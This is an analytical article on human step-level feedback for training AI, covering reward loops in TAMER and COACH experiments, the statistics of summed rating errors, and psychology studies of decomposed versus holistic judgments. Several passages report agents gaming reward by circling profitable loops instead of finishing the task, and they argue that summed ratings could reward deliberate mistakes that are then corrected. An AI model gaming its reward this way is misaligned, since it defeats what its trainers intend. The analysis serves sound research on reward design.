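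Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate which actions are right, and expect the learner to understand them that way. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that only one person's feedback fitted the pattern that would suit a reward-maximising learner. But people communicated different things. One group of 16 rewarded almost any move onto a path tile, even a move away from the house, so a dog could accumulate reward just by pacing back and forth. They apparently meant "this is allowed", whereas another group of 15 meant "this is the right move". Misunderstanding the task explains little of this, because 11 of the 16 had mentioned getting to the house when they described it beforehand.

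In three further experiments, with 180 people each, participants trained agents that learned from their feedback as they gave it. Some agents maximised total reward, and others treated each reward as evidence about which action the teacher wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but were much more successful at getting the second kind to finish. The reward-maximising agents often kept collecting points on the path, and people did not respond by reducing the rewards for intermediate steps. Agents that planned ahead using a map of the grid generally did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding loops with a net positive reward. Every kind of agent could learn the task from simulated teachers that gave a large reward for arriving and punished walking backwards or entering the garden.

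### The surplus of praise

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, linked these loops to a general habit of giving more praise than criticism. Of 46 people who had trained agents on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 had given more positive than negative feedback, including eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines a game.

Knox and Stone then had new agents maximise the modelled feedback of the 19 Mountain Car trainers at different discount factors. The discount factor sets how much an agent values later rewards, from 0, where it considers only the next reward, to 1, where it counts all future rewards equally. At 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and the five agents that Knox and Stone watched each kept repeating roughly the same circuit. Mild discounting may not prevent this. At a discount factor of 0.99, an endless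 loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, so reaching the goal has to be worth more than 50 for the agent to prefer it.

The original trainers had worked with agents that acted on immediate feedback, and might have rated a far-sighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which 42 people trained agents live on a 30-tile maze. Trainers adapted, and most of those with the most far-sighted agents gave more punishment than reward, but success still fell sharply as the discount factor rose. Thirty-five of the 42 trainers gave feedback that contained at least one profitable loop, as did half of those who mostly punished, so being stricter overall does not reliably prevent such loops.

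It worked better to change the task so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start instead of ending the session. The agent could then keep collecting reward after it finished, and success was about the same at every discount factor below 1. Far-sighted agents also seemed to learn more about the goal itself. After the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, while none with a factor of 0.7 or below did. Summing people's step ratings can therefore be useful in the right setting, but it is less clear how this change would apply to a written answer, which has to end.

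### Ratings that depend on past behaviour

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people rate the same step differently depending on the learner's earlier behavior. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain tiles. In the first two rounds, the dog cut straight across the forbidden tiles, took a safe detour, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

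On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that detour an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the forbidden tiles, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route. Ratings varied a lot within each group, but the change from praise to criticism is informative because tiredness doesn't explain it. Tiredness could explain why earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

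MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm, COACH, on the idea that feedback measures an action's advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q is the total reward expected after taking action a in situation s, and V is the total expected from the learner's current behaviour. The advantage is Q minus V, so it is zero if the learner already takes the action every time. A mediocre action's advantage is positive while the learner is doing something worse and becomes negative once it has learned something better. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that TAMER instead treats feedback as the value of an action under the best possible behaviour, which doesn't depend on what the learner does now.

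The difference between these interpretations can reverse the effect of a reward. In one demonstration, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach a robot running TAMER to stay still near a ball. Later, the trainer gave it a single reward for staying still, and it drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a lower score than the earlier burst and reduced its estimate for staying still. Under COACH, any reward makes the action more likely. COACH also learned all five behaviours the researchers tested on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed at the two most complex. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports, so these results are weak evidence of how well COACH would work for other people.

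People's ratings seem to combine correctness with improvement. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, people's rewards fell as a dog improved, but after seven perfect days they were still giving its correct intermediate steps roughly 0.4 out of a possible 1. If they had been rating only improvement, a fully trained dog would have received nothing for walking correctly. Researchers don't always describe the standard of comparison in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH, describes feedback as comparing recent behaviour with the trainer's desired policy, whereas the advantage formula compares it with the learner's current policy.

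The effect is probably weaker when people label written solutions, because they usually aren't teaching a learner whose progress they can follow. It could still occur, though, because someone who has labelled hundreds of answers from one model may come to expect a certain mistake and rate generously when the model avoids it.

### How display and segmentation affect ratings

Raters can judge only what they see of a step. In *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), 17 students and industry researchers compared three AI agents that search the web and write long reports. They asked 176 questions, voted for the better of two reports on each, and could also vote individual steps up or down. GPT Researcher ranked first on its final reports, but only 75% of the votes on its steps were positive, compared with 91% for Perplexity's agent, which ranked second, and 90% for a simple baseline, which ranked third.

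The researchers think the likely reason is how the steps appeared on screen. GPT Researcher runs several searches in parallel and displayed loosely ordered, often minimal messages, such as a notice that it was planning subtasks. The baseline showed its reasoning along with each action. A rater who sees only a brief notice has little basis for judging the work behind it.

People could also vote on passages they highlighted in the final reports, and these votes fit that explanation. If the paper's column headings are swapped, as they appear to be, the votes were 89% positive for GPT Researcher, 90% for Perplexity and 79% for the baseline, so GPT Researcher did badly only on its steps. But nobody rated the same steps in two formats, so GPT Researcher may have taken poor steps and made up for them in the final report. Its first place is also uncertain, because on four test questions that several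 people judged, they mostly preferred it to Perplexity but split about evenly between it and the baseline.

In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues studied how the information an agent displays affects its trainer. Some agents showed how confident they were in their actions, and others summarised their past performance. Knox and Stone report that these displays changed both how much feedback people gave and how well the agents learned. But some interface changes make no visible difference. Ho and colleagues relabelled their slider to offer only physical rewards and punishments in one version and only praise and scolding in another. With the first version, 36 of 40 people created profitable loops, compared with 35 of 40 with the second.

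What people express also depends on how the output is divided into steps. In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for people to rate each action. Knox and Stone had TAMER spread each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. People were rating a short stretch of driving, and a formula divided each rating among the actions in it.

A written answer has to be divided into steps before it can be rated, and the division affects the ratings. In the original rice answer, a rater who judges each line on its own terms gives the faulty conversion in step 4 a minus and the multiplication in step 5 a plus. If both steps appear on one line, the rater has to give them a single label, probably a minus, and the correct multiplication gets no credit. With longer steps, each rating becomes a small holistic judgment. Very short steps may contain nothing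 to judge. For example, "750 g is" is neither true nor false without the number that follows.

### What precise instructions leave unsolved

People in these experiments may have improvised because nobody told them exactly what a rating should mean. Developers can write a labelling guide, as Lightman and colleagues did for their mathematical solutions. If the guide tells raters to mark only whether each line follows from the lines before it and to ignore everything else, they have no reason to reward improvement or effort. Training raters can also help, as it did in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery game.

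This reply is mostly right about correctness in mathematics. It is less convincing for live training, where Knox and Stone suggest that some learning methods may be incompatible with human feedback even after instruction and practice. They advise designers to choose a method that suits the ratings people naturally give. But even a clearly defined label doesn't determine how much the step contributed to the whole answer, and summing the ratings requires knowing that.

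Redundant steps are hard to rate because a repeated calculation can also serve as a check. Suppose an answer correctly works out the 750 g of rice by one method and then again by another. A rating guide could give the second calculation no credit because it repeats the first, but it would have been the most valuable step in the answer if it had exposed a mistake. Checking is useful because there is no way to know in advance whether it will find anything, and a rule that rewards only checks that find a mistake doesn't account for this.

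Summing step ratings can reward a system for making errors and then correcting them. Suppose a system writes that 750 g is 0.075 kg, then corrects this to 0.75 kg. If the mistake scores −1 and the correction +1, they cancel out, and the answer ends up one point behind one that made the conversion correctly the first time. That seems reasonable. But a rater who is impressed by the correction might give it +2. Each corrected mistake then adds a net point, so a system trained on the sum can raise its total by making mistakes in order to fix them. Raters who stop at the first error avoid this problem, but they give no credit for the correction.

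Some steps matter only in combination. Suppose a program has two bugs, either of which crashes it, and an AI system fixes one and then the other. A rater looking for visible progress gives the first fix 0, because the program still crashes, and the second fix 1, although the order was arbitrary. A rater who asks whether the program would work without each fix gives both of them 1, for a total of 2, although there is only one working program. Giving each fix half a point makes the total right, but the rater has to know about both bugs and therefore judge the program as a whole.

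## How rating errors combine in a sum

Even if raters agree on what a step rating means, and the value of an answer is the sum of the values of its steps, each rating will still be slightly wrong, and adding the ratings adds their errors. Some errors cancel and others accumulate, so the total can be more or less accurate than a single judgment of the whole answer.

### Bias and noise in the total

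Let an answer have n steps, and write the rating of step i as

rating = tᵢ + b + eᵢ,

where tᵢ is the step's true value, b is a bias that affects every step equally, and eᵢ is noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The sum of the ratings is the true total, plus nb, plus the sum of the noise terms. Bias therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. A rater who scores each step 0.2 too high scores a ten-step answer 2 too high.

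Noise grows more slowly if the errors on different steps are independent. Their variances add up to nσ², so the standard deviation of the total is σ√n. With ten steps and σ = 1, that is about 3.16 rather than 10, because ratings that are too high partly offset ratings that are too low.

Correlated errors cancel less. If the noise on any two steps has correlation ρ, each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of steps adds 2ρσ² to the variance, and the total becomes

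nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, the variance for ten steps is 37 and the standard deviation is 6.08, almost twice as large as with independent errors. Most of the variance comes from error the steps share, such as the rater's leniency. A shared error with a variance of 0.3 is added ten times, so it contributes 10² × 0.3 = 30. The errors specific to each step contribute only 10 × 0.7 = 7. For a forty-step answer, the shared error contributes 480 and the step-specific errors 28.

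Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, so for the sum it is

n²b² + nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

and for a holistic judgment with bias B and noise τ it is B² + τ². The two are comparable only on the same scale. If raters score ten steps out of 10, the total is out of 100, so a holistic score out of 10 has to be multiplied by ten, along with its errors.

### The break-even correlation

Setting the two mean squared errors equal gives the correlation at which the sum loses its advantage:

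ρ* = [(B² + τ² − n²b²) / (nσ²) − 1] / (n − 1).

With ten steps, σ = 1, τ = 4 for the holistic judgment, and no bias in either method, the holistic judgment has a mean squared error of 16. The sum's is 10 if errors are independent and 37 if ρ = 0.3. The two errors are equal at ρ = (1.6 − 1) / 9, or about 0.067. If the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 1, the sum loses its advantage once raters' leniency varies with a standard deviation of only 0.26 points.

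Bias in the step ratings lowers the threshold further. With a bias of 0.2 per step and an unbiased holistic judgment, the two methods are equally accurate when the correlation between step errors is only 0.022. With a bias of 0.3 per step, the sum is less accurate than the holistic judgment even when the noise is independent, because the sum's squared bias (9) plus its noise variance (10) is more than the holistic judgment's error variance (16).

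These numbers make the sum look fragile, but they depend heavily on τ. Without bias, the break-even correlation rises quickly as holistic judgments get noisier:

| Holistic noise τ | Break-even correlation ρ* |
|---|---|
| 3.16 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1 |

A holistic rater with a τ of 4 is rather precise. Dividing by ten gives 0.4 points per step, so this rater judges the average quality of the steps 2.5 times as precisely as a step rater judges any single step. If both raters are equally precise on a ten-point scale, τ is 10 and the sum is less noisy than the holistic rating at any correlation below 1.

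It also matters whether τ can stay at 4 while ρ rises. A lenient person is probably lenient about whole answers too. If holistic raters scored each step in their heads and added the scores, their judgments would contain all the noise of the sum plus any slips in mental arithmetic, and writing the step scores down could only help. A holistic judgment can be less noisy only if the rater does something other than add, such as checking the final answer directly. People often judge by other rules, so this is possible, but it has to be measured for each task. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* gives some evidence that holistic judgments can be steady, since people's direct assessments of the outcomes of air pollution policies were quite reliable over two weeks.

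Comparing answers removes some of these errors. A constant bias of 0.2 per step adds 2 to every ten-step answer, so it doesn't change their ranking. But it adds 3 to a fifteen-step answer, giving it a one-point advantage over a ten-step answer because of length alone. Leniency also cancels if one person rates two answers of equal length. In the example with ρ = 0.3, the difference between the two totals has a noise variance of 14 with one rater and 74 with a different rater for each answer. Leniency cancels when a rater chooses directly between two whole answers too, because it applies to both.

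### Adding, rotating and calibrating raters

A developer can reduce the noise in several ways. The table continues the example (ten steps, σ = 1, ρ = 0.3 and a bias of 0.2 per step) on the assumption that the correlation comes entirely from differences in raters' leniency.

| Who rates the ten steps | Ratings per answer | Noise variance of the total | Bias of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 10 | 37 | 2 |
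| Two raters, five steps each | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| Ten raters, one step each | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Ten raters, all ten steps each, averaged | 100 | 3.7 | 2 |
| One rater, calibrated on 20 reference steps | 10 | 10.5 | 0 |

Having a different person rate each step reduces the variance from 37 to 10 without collecting more ratings, because a lenient rater now affects only one step. But someone who rates step 9 in context has to read steps 1 to 8, so ten people repeat much of the reading that one person did before.

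Averaging several complete sets of ratings reduces the noise of both methods in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the break-even correlation when neither method is biased. When both are biased, a large enough panel removes almost all the noise, and which method is better depends almost entirely on whether the sum's bias, nb, is larger than the holistic rating's bias, B. The sum could therefore be better with one rater but worse with fifty.

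Calibration means having raters score reference steps whose values are already known, then subtracting each rater's average error from their other ratings. Perfect calibration would leave only the errors specific to each step, with a total variance of 7. In practice, the estimate of a rater's leniency is noisy, and subtracting it from ten steps multiplies its error by ten in the sum. This adds 3.5 to the variance with 20 reference steps and 14 with five. The total variance with five is therefore 21, which keeps most of the benefit over an uncalibrated rater, but rotation would have done better.

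Calibrating raters removes a bias they all share only if the reference scores come from a more accurate source than the raters themselves. Calibrating them against their own group's average removes the differences between strict and lenient raters but leaves the group's average error unchanged.

The correlation may also come from the answer, for example from its confident tone, in which case rotating raters doesn't help much. Suppose 0.1 of the 0.3 correlation comes from the answer and 0.2 from the rater. With ten raters taking one step each, the noise variance is 19, compared with 10 if the errors were independent, and adding more raters can't bring it below 10. The noise in holistic judgments probably has a similar lower limit.

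### How far to divide a judgment

Decision analysts worked on these problems decades before anyone trained a reward model. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, modelled what happens when people estimate a probability in parts. Suppose someone wants the chance that a long proof is right, and finds it easier to think about separately for proofs that use a standard method and proofs that don't. Then

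P(right) = P(right | standard) × P(standard) + P(right | other) × P(other).

The model treats every probability on the right-hand side as a true score plus random error and allows errors of the same type to be correlated. If errors in the conditional probabilities are unrelated to errors in P(standard) and P(other), the variance of the result has three parts: one from errors in the conditional probabilities, one from errors in the probabilities of the two methods, and a small one from the products of these errors.

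Suppose the two conditional probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, half of proofs use the standard method, and each judgment has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors in the conditional probabilities are independent, the variance of the sum is 0.005 + 0.0016 + 0.0002 = 0.0068. Its standard deviation is 0.082, which is 18% lower than that of a direct estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1. If those errors have a correlation of 0.3, the reduction is only 9%. Misjudging how common the standard method is adds little error, because overestimating P(standard) means underestimating P(other) by the same amount, so the effects partly cancel.

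Ravinder and colleagues concluded that decomposition can reduce error considerably, especially when people can judge the parts more precisely than the whole, but that adding more parts helps only up to a point. *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder and Kleinmuntz, 1991) extended the analysis to options that people evaluate by scoring several attributes and adding up the scores.

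*Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, a Virginia Tech dissertation by Cho (1992), examines where that point is. It models an overall score as a weighted average of N attribute scores, with weights that sum to 1. The average has 1/√N times the noise of a holistic score if the weights are equal, the errors are independent, and each attribute score is as noisy as a holistic score on the same scale. Going from one attribute to two removes 29% of the noise, and the next three additions remove 18%, 13% and 10% of the remaining noise. A developer who stops when another attribute would remove less than 10% stops at five attributes, or at ten if the threshold is 5%.

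Correlated errors would make these gains run out much sooner. With ρ = 0.3, the 10% rule stops at two attributes and the 5% rule at four. The average has at least √0.3, or about 55%, of the noise in a single score, however many attributes there are. *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder, 1992) reports an experiment in which using five attributes instead of three made no significant difference to the noise. Correlated errors could explain that result, though different people rated the three- and five-attribute sets.

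Unequal weights also reduce the benefit. If one attribute has 91% of the weight and nine others have 1% each, the average has 91% of the main attribute's noise, because the other nine have too little weight to cancel much of it. Cho describes Armstrong's earlier argument that decomposition works best when the parts are fairly independent, about equally important, and each backed by good information. A proof with one difficult step and nine routine ones doesn't meet the condition of equal importance.

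Cho calculates that splitting a judgment in two could increase its noise by as much as 22% when people have to judge the weights as well as the scores. This worst case seems too pessimistic. It assumes that every attribute gets the highest possible score, but if the weights add up to 1, identical scores give the same weighted average whatever the weights are, so errors in the weights matter only to the extent that the scores differ.

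### Errors in the formula

We have assumed so far that the true value of an answer is the sum of the values of its steps. If it isn't, even perfect step ratings produce the wrong total. Cho calls such mistakes modelling errors, and gives as examples leaving out something important, choosing the wrong formula, and ignoring how parts depend on each other.

The simplest error comes from giving steps the wrong weights. Suppose a ten-step solution is worth 10 points, with 5.5 for the key step and 0.5 for each of the others, but the formula gives every correct step one point. A solution that fails only at the key step is worth 4.5, and one that fails only at a routine step is worth 9.5. Both score 9, and rating the steps more carefully can't separate them.

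In an unweighted sum, the weight of an idea depends on how many steps the writer divides it into. A calculation written as four steps counts four times as much as the same calculation written as one. Asking people to set the weights may not solve this, because the division also affects the weights they choose. Cho describes an experiment by Weber in which people weighted the qualities they wanted in a car. Some saw cost per mile as a single attribute, while others saw it split into depreciation and yearly operating costs. The second group gave the two parts together significantly more weight than the first group gave the single attribute.

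Dawes and Corrigan, whose argument Cho also summarises, defended simple sums on the grounds that somewhat wrong weights make little practical difference when each input pushes the result in a consistent direction and the measurements are noisy. Those conditions probably hold for many ratings of clarity, relevance and accuracy. They don't hold when the effect of a part changes direction, as when the same conclusion strengthens an essay with one opening but contradicts a different opening.

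Interactions can also produce very large errors. If a ten-step proof is worth 10 when every step holds and nothing otherwise, a proof with one bad step is worth 0 but scores 9. Its squared error is 81 with flawless raters, about five times the 16 of the noisy holistic judgment in the earlier example. Let m be the amount by which the formula overvalues an answer. The mean squared error of its total is then

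(nb + m)² + nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

More raters and better calibration can reduce everything in this expression except m. Cho suspects that as people divide a judgment more finely, random error shrinks but modelling error grows, so total error falls and then rises. The dissertation derives only the fall. The rise is a conjecture, though a plausible one for written answers, because more of their value lies in the connections between steps when the steps are finer.

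### Yes-or-no labels

Many step labels indicate only whether a step is right. If a rater mislabels 2% of steps and the errors are independent, the chance that all the labels in a 20-step solution are correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

The effect of these errors depends on how the labels are used. If the score is the number of correct steps, the expected number of mistakes is only 0.4, and most totals are off by at most one. If a solution passes only when every step has a plus, the rater rejects 33% of flawless solutions. A solution with one wrong step passes only about 1.4% of the time, because the rater has to miss that step and label the other 19 correctly. Under this rule, independent errors on single steps create a consistent bias against long, correct solutions.

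Correlation between rating errors makes the count of correct steps noisier, but it also means that fewer solutions contain any mistake. Suppose a rater is attentive for 90% of solutions, with an error rate of 1%, and distracted for the rest, with an error rate of 11%. The overall error rate is still 2%, but the chance that all 20 labels in a solution are right rises to about 75%, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer solutions.

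If three raters err independently, taking their majority label lowers the error rate per step from 2% to about 0.12%. All 20 labels are then correct about 98% of the time.

Yes-or-no labels also break the assumption of a constant bias, because a rater can only err downwards on a correct step and upwards on an incorrect one. With a 20% error rate in both directions, a 20-step solution with every step correct averages 16 pluses and one with ten correct steps averages ten, so a true difference of ten shrinks to six.

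### Smaller spread and better measurement

When raters' scores move closer together, it is tempting to conclude that the new rating method is better. But if every rater gave every answer 7 out of 10, the scores would match perfectly and contain no information. What matters is how large the noise is compared with the real differences between outputs. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

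where the signal is the part of the scores that reflects stable differences between outputs.

Suppose raters score whole answers out of 100, with a signal standard deviation of 12 and a noise standard deviation of 9. The reliability is 144 / (144 + 81) = 0.64. They then score the same answers on many attributes and average the results, which reduces the noise to 3. If the signal falls from 12 to 4, the reliability is still 16 / (16 + 9) = 0.64. Raters would differ a third as much on the same answer, but their scores would distinguish between answers no more reliably. If the signal falls to 3, the reliability drops to 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5, so the new method is worse even though raters differ less.

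Averaging can easily shrink the signal, because few answers are good or bad at everything. The same formula that describes how errors add up also describes the true values. If the true values of an answer's steps vary with standard deviation s and have correlation r with each other, the ratio of signal variance to noise variance in the sum is

(s² / σ²) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The sum is therefore more reliable than a single step rating only if r is greater than ρ, meaning that the steps' true qualities are more strongly correlated than the rating errors. With ten steps and s = σ, a single rating has a reliability of 0.5. The sum has a reliability of 0.79 if r = 0.3 and the errors are independent (ρ = 0). If the two correlations are swapped, so that r = 0 and ρ = 0.3, the sum's reliability falls to 0.21 and the total mostly measures how lenient the rater is.

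In an experiment by Cho, people evaluated six imaginary jobs at four levels of detail, from one overall score to scores on twelve specific attributes, then again two weeks later. The more detailed the evaluation, the closer their second scores were to their first. But the correlation between the two sets of scores did not change significantly, so there was no clear sign that the added detail made people more consistent about which jobs were better. With only six jobs, a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. The difference between closer scores and a more consistent order matters for reward models because best-of-N selection depends on the order. Halving every score would halve the gap between first and second scores without changing the order.

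Retesting the same person also misses some of the noise in a pool of raters. A rater who is equally lenient both times looks perfectly consistent, but when different people rate different answers, differences in their leniency add noise to the comparison. This noise grows with each step added to the total.

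## Experiments on decomposed and holistic ratings in psychology

Whether a sum is more accurate than a holistic judgment depends on how noisy each kind of rating is and how strongly the errors in the parts are correlated, and only experiments can measure these. Psychologists have compared the two methods on conference talks, jobs, forecasts, medical skills and school essays. Most of these experiments split the judgment by attribute rather than by step. Their results disagree, partly because researchers measured success differently, including by agreement between raters, stability over time and closeness to a known answer.

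### Talks, lectures and colleges

The US National Institutes of Health once refused to have reviewers rate grant proposals one criterion at a time, because nobody had compared that method with overall ratings on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes made this comparison in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (2006). Participants rated convention presentations with either one overall score or a score on each of five criteria. Scoring the criteria separately produced higher agreement among raters in four of the six sessions. The difference was statistically significant in three of those four sessions and across all six combined. In a second study, with posters, separate scores again produced higher agreement, but the difference was not statistically significant.

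The criterion scores also varied less in 35 of the 43 sessions. That is weak evidence on its own, because averaging several ratings narrows the spread of scores whether or not it makes them better. The gain in agreement is stronger evidence, but raters may also agree because they share a taste for polished slides.

In *Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement*, Jako and Murphy (1990) had participants rate videotaped lectures at three levels of detail. Dividing the judgment more finely improved both interrater agreement and accuracy. Jako and Murphy also tested a method that resembles counting good and bad steps, in which raters estimated how often the lecturer did various effective and ineffective things, and the relative frequencies determined the score. This improved neither agreement nor accuracy. But these raters were estimating frequencies,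 whereas a step rater labels each step while looking at it.

In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010), people evaluated colleges and job applicants. In the two college experiments, combined ratings of four characteristics followed those characteristics more closely than overall ratings did. This result is almost guaranteed, because the sum of four such ratings depends on little else. A fairer test is whether the ratings matched people's choices between pairs of colleges. Combined ratings matched those choices better than overall ratings did when people evaluated 10 colleges, but not when they evaluated 60. Developers who train reward models on pairwise choices therefore have reason to expect similar rankings from either method in some settings.

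Participants in all three experiments preferred to give overall ratings. The researchers suspected that an overall rating makes it easier to include appealing criteria that shouldn't count. The experiment with job applicants gave this some support, because separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics.

### Workers' ratings of their own jobs

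Cornelius and Lyness (1980), in *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses*, asked 115 workers to evaluate their own jobs on 13 scales, and tested three methods:

- Workers rated the whole job directly.
- They rated each task in the job, and a formula combined the task ratings.
- They rated each task and then rated the whole job themselves.

The formula produced the best agreement between workers. Direct ratings of the whole job were just as stable over time and matched the ratings of job analysts and supervisors just as well. The mixed method, rating the tasks and then the whole job, was the worst on every measure. The sessions were three to eight weeks apart, and a summary by the finance writer Wesley Gray gives the correlations with workers' original ratings as .82 for the formula, .80 for direct ratings and .60 for the mixed method.

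Cornelius and Lyness's result suggests that labeling each step first could make a rater's overall score worse. This is a risk of the mixed method, which might appeal to developers because it seems to provide both kinds of data for little extra work. Raters may lose track of the whole after rating many parts, or they may try to combine the ratings in their heads, as the formula would, and do it badly. Either explanation could apply to a long answer, though a text in front of the rater should be easier to keep in mind than a whole job.

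Other studies of jobs found that neither method was consistently better. *The Impact of Raters' Cognition on Judgment Accuracy* (Sanchez and Levine, 1994) compared task ratings with whole-job ratings from 86 workers in three jobs. Rating the tasks generally improved the results when the tasks were less complex than the whole job. Some jobs consist of a few difficult tasks, and splitting such a job doesn't give the rater anything easier to judge.

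In *Holistic versus Decomposed Rating Scales* (2003), a Virginia Tech study, 303 students completed 17 broad items and 160 specific ones, in some conditions while remembering an eight-digit number. Ratings with and without the number correlated at .74 for the broad items and .66 for the specific ones, so the broad ratings were more stable. But raters agreed with each other significantly less when they answered the broad items while remembering the number than in any other condition.

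The two methods can also give different answers. *Holistic versus decomposed ratings of general dimensions of work activity* compared single-item ratings from O*NET, a US database of occupations, with statistical combinations of many specific ratings, and found that the two converged poorly. Some of the difference may come from the raters. *Pay Attention! The Liabilities of Respondent Experience and Carelessness* found that the relationship between managers' specific and broad ratings depended on the managers' carelessness and their experience with the tasks. A mismatch therefore doesn't show which kind of rating is wrong.

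### Combining ratings by formula or by expert

People may be better at rating the parts of something than at combining those ratings. Research on hiring and university admissions tests the combining step by giving experts and formulas the same information. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of this kind, with inputs that included test scores, interviews and practical exercises. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and later outcomes.

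| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Results of job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had more information than the formula used. With the strictest correction for overfitting, the formula's advantage disappeared for two outcomes but did not reverse.

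Many of these formulas, unlike a plain sum of step ratings, had weights fitted to past results. But in eight of the 25 comparisons the formula weighted every input equally, and in all eight it correlated with the outcome more strongly than the experts' judgments did, by .07 to .17. The experts' judgments had the higher correlation in only one of the 25, in which faculty ratings of 38 students correlated with the outcome at .74 and a weighted sum at .54.

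Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found a smaller advantage for formulas across studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Kuncel and colleagues attribute the experts' disadvantage mainly to inconsistency. An interviewer might weigh past achievements heavily for one candidate and very lightly for the next, and these changes usually add more noise than insight. They describe research in which a formula using an expert's own average weights predicted better than the expert.

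This is good evidence for using a formula once people have scored the parts, but weaker evidence that a sum of step ratings will beat a holistic judgment, because a holistic rater reads the answer itself rather than mentally averaging a set of scores. Fixed weights also suit hiring better than writing. Kuncel and colleagues say that nobody has observed a weight changing from positive to negative in hiring, but the same conclusion can strengthen one essay and contradict another.

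### Parts that are harder to judge than the whole

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested decomposition on factual quantities, which have correct answers. In the study, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Some people estimated each quantity directly. Others estimated components, such as the US population, which a formula then multiplied together. The table gives the average factor by which people were wrong, so 1 is a perfect score and 10 means a typical estimate was ten times too high or too low.

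| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct estimate | Estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
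| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition reduced the error for five of the six very large quantities and increased it for three of the four smaller ones. Only five of the ten differences were individually significant, four of them reductions (the coin, the area, the accidents and the wheat) and one an increase (the immigrants). The evidence that decomposition helps with large, unfamiliar numbers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases error for smaller ones, although the combined increase for the smaller quantities was also significant.

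The method failed on the question about immigrants. People disagreed about each component as much as about the final number, so the components were no easier to estimate. Their errors in the components were also correlated. The middle half of the direct estimates spanned a factor of ten, while the middle half of the decomposed estimates spanned a factor of about 140.

Multiplying the components made this worse. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that if two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). The sum of two step scores that are each 20% too high is only 20% too high, so the losses in this experiment probably overstate the risk of adding up ratings.

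The gains probably also overstate the benefit of step ratings. Decomposition helped people avoid directly guessing numbers in the millions, which they have little feel for. A holistic rater choosing a mark out of ten has no comparable difficulty, so step ratings have no error as large as a factor of 93 to remove.

### Dividing the work among several people

A study of sales forecasting comes closer to summed ratings, because the quantity to be predicted was itself a sum. In *The Sum and Its Parts*, Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas showed students 80 periods of past demand and asked them for 30 forecasts, one period at a time. Some students forecast two products separately, and the researchers added the forecasts. Others forecast only one product, and the researchers paired them at random with someone who had forecast the other. A third group saw only the total and forecast it directly. The table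 gives the average size of the error in the total.

| Demand for the two products | One person forecasts both | A different person for each | Direct forecast of the total | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 84.0 | 82.9 | 88.7 | 70.9 |
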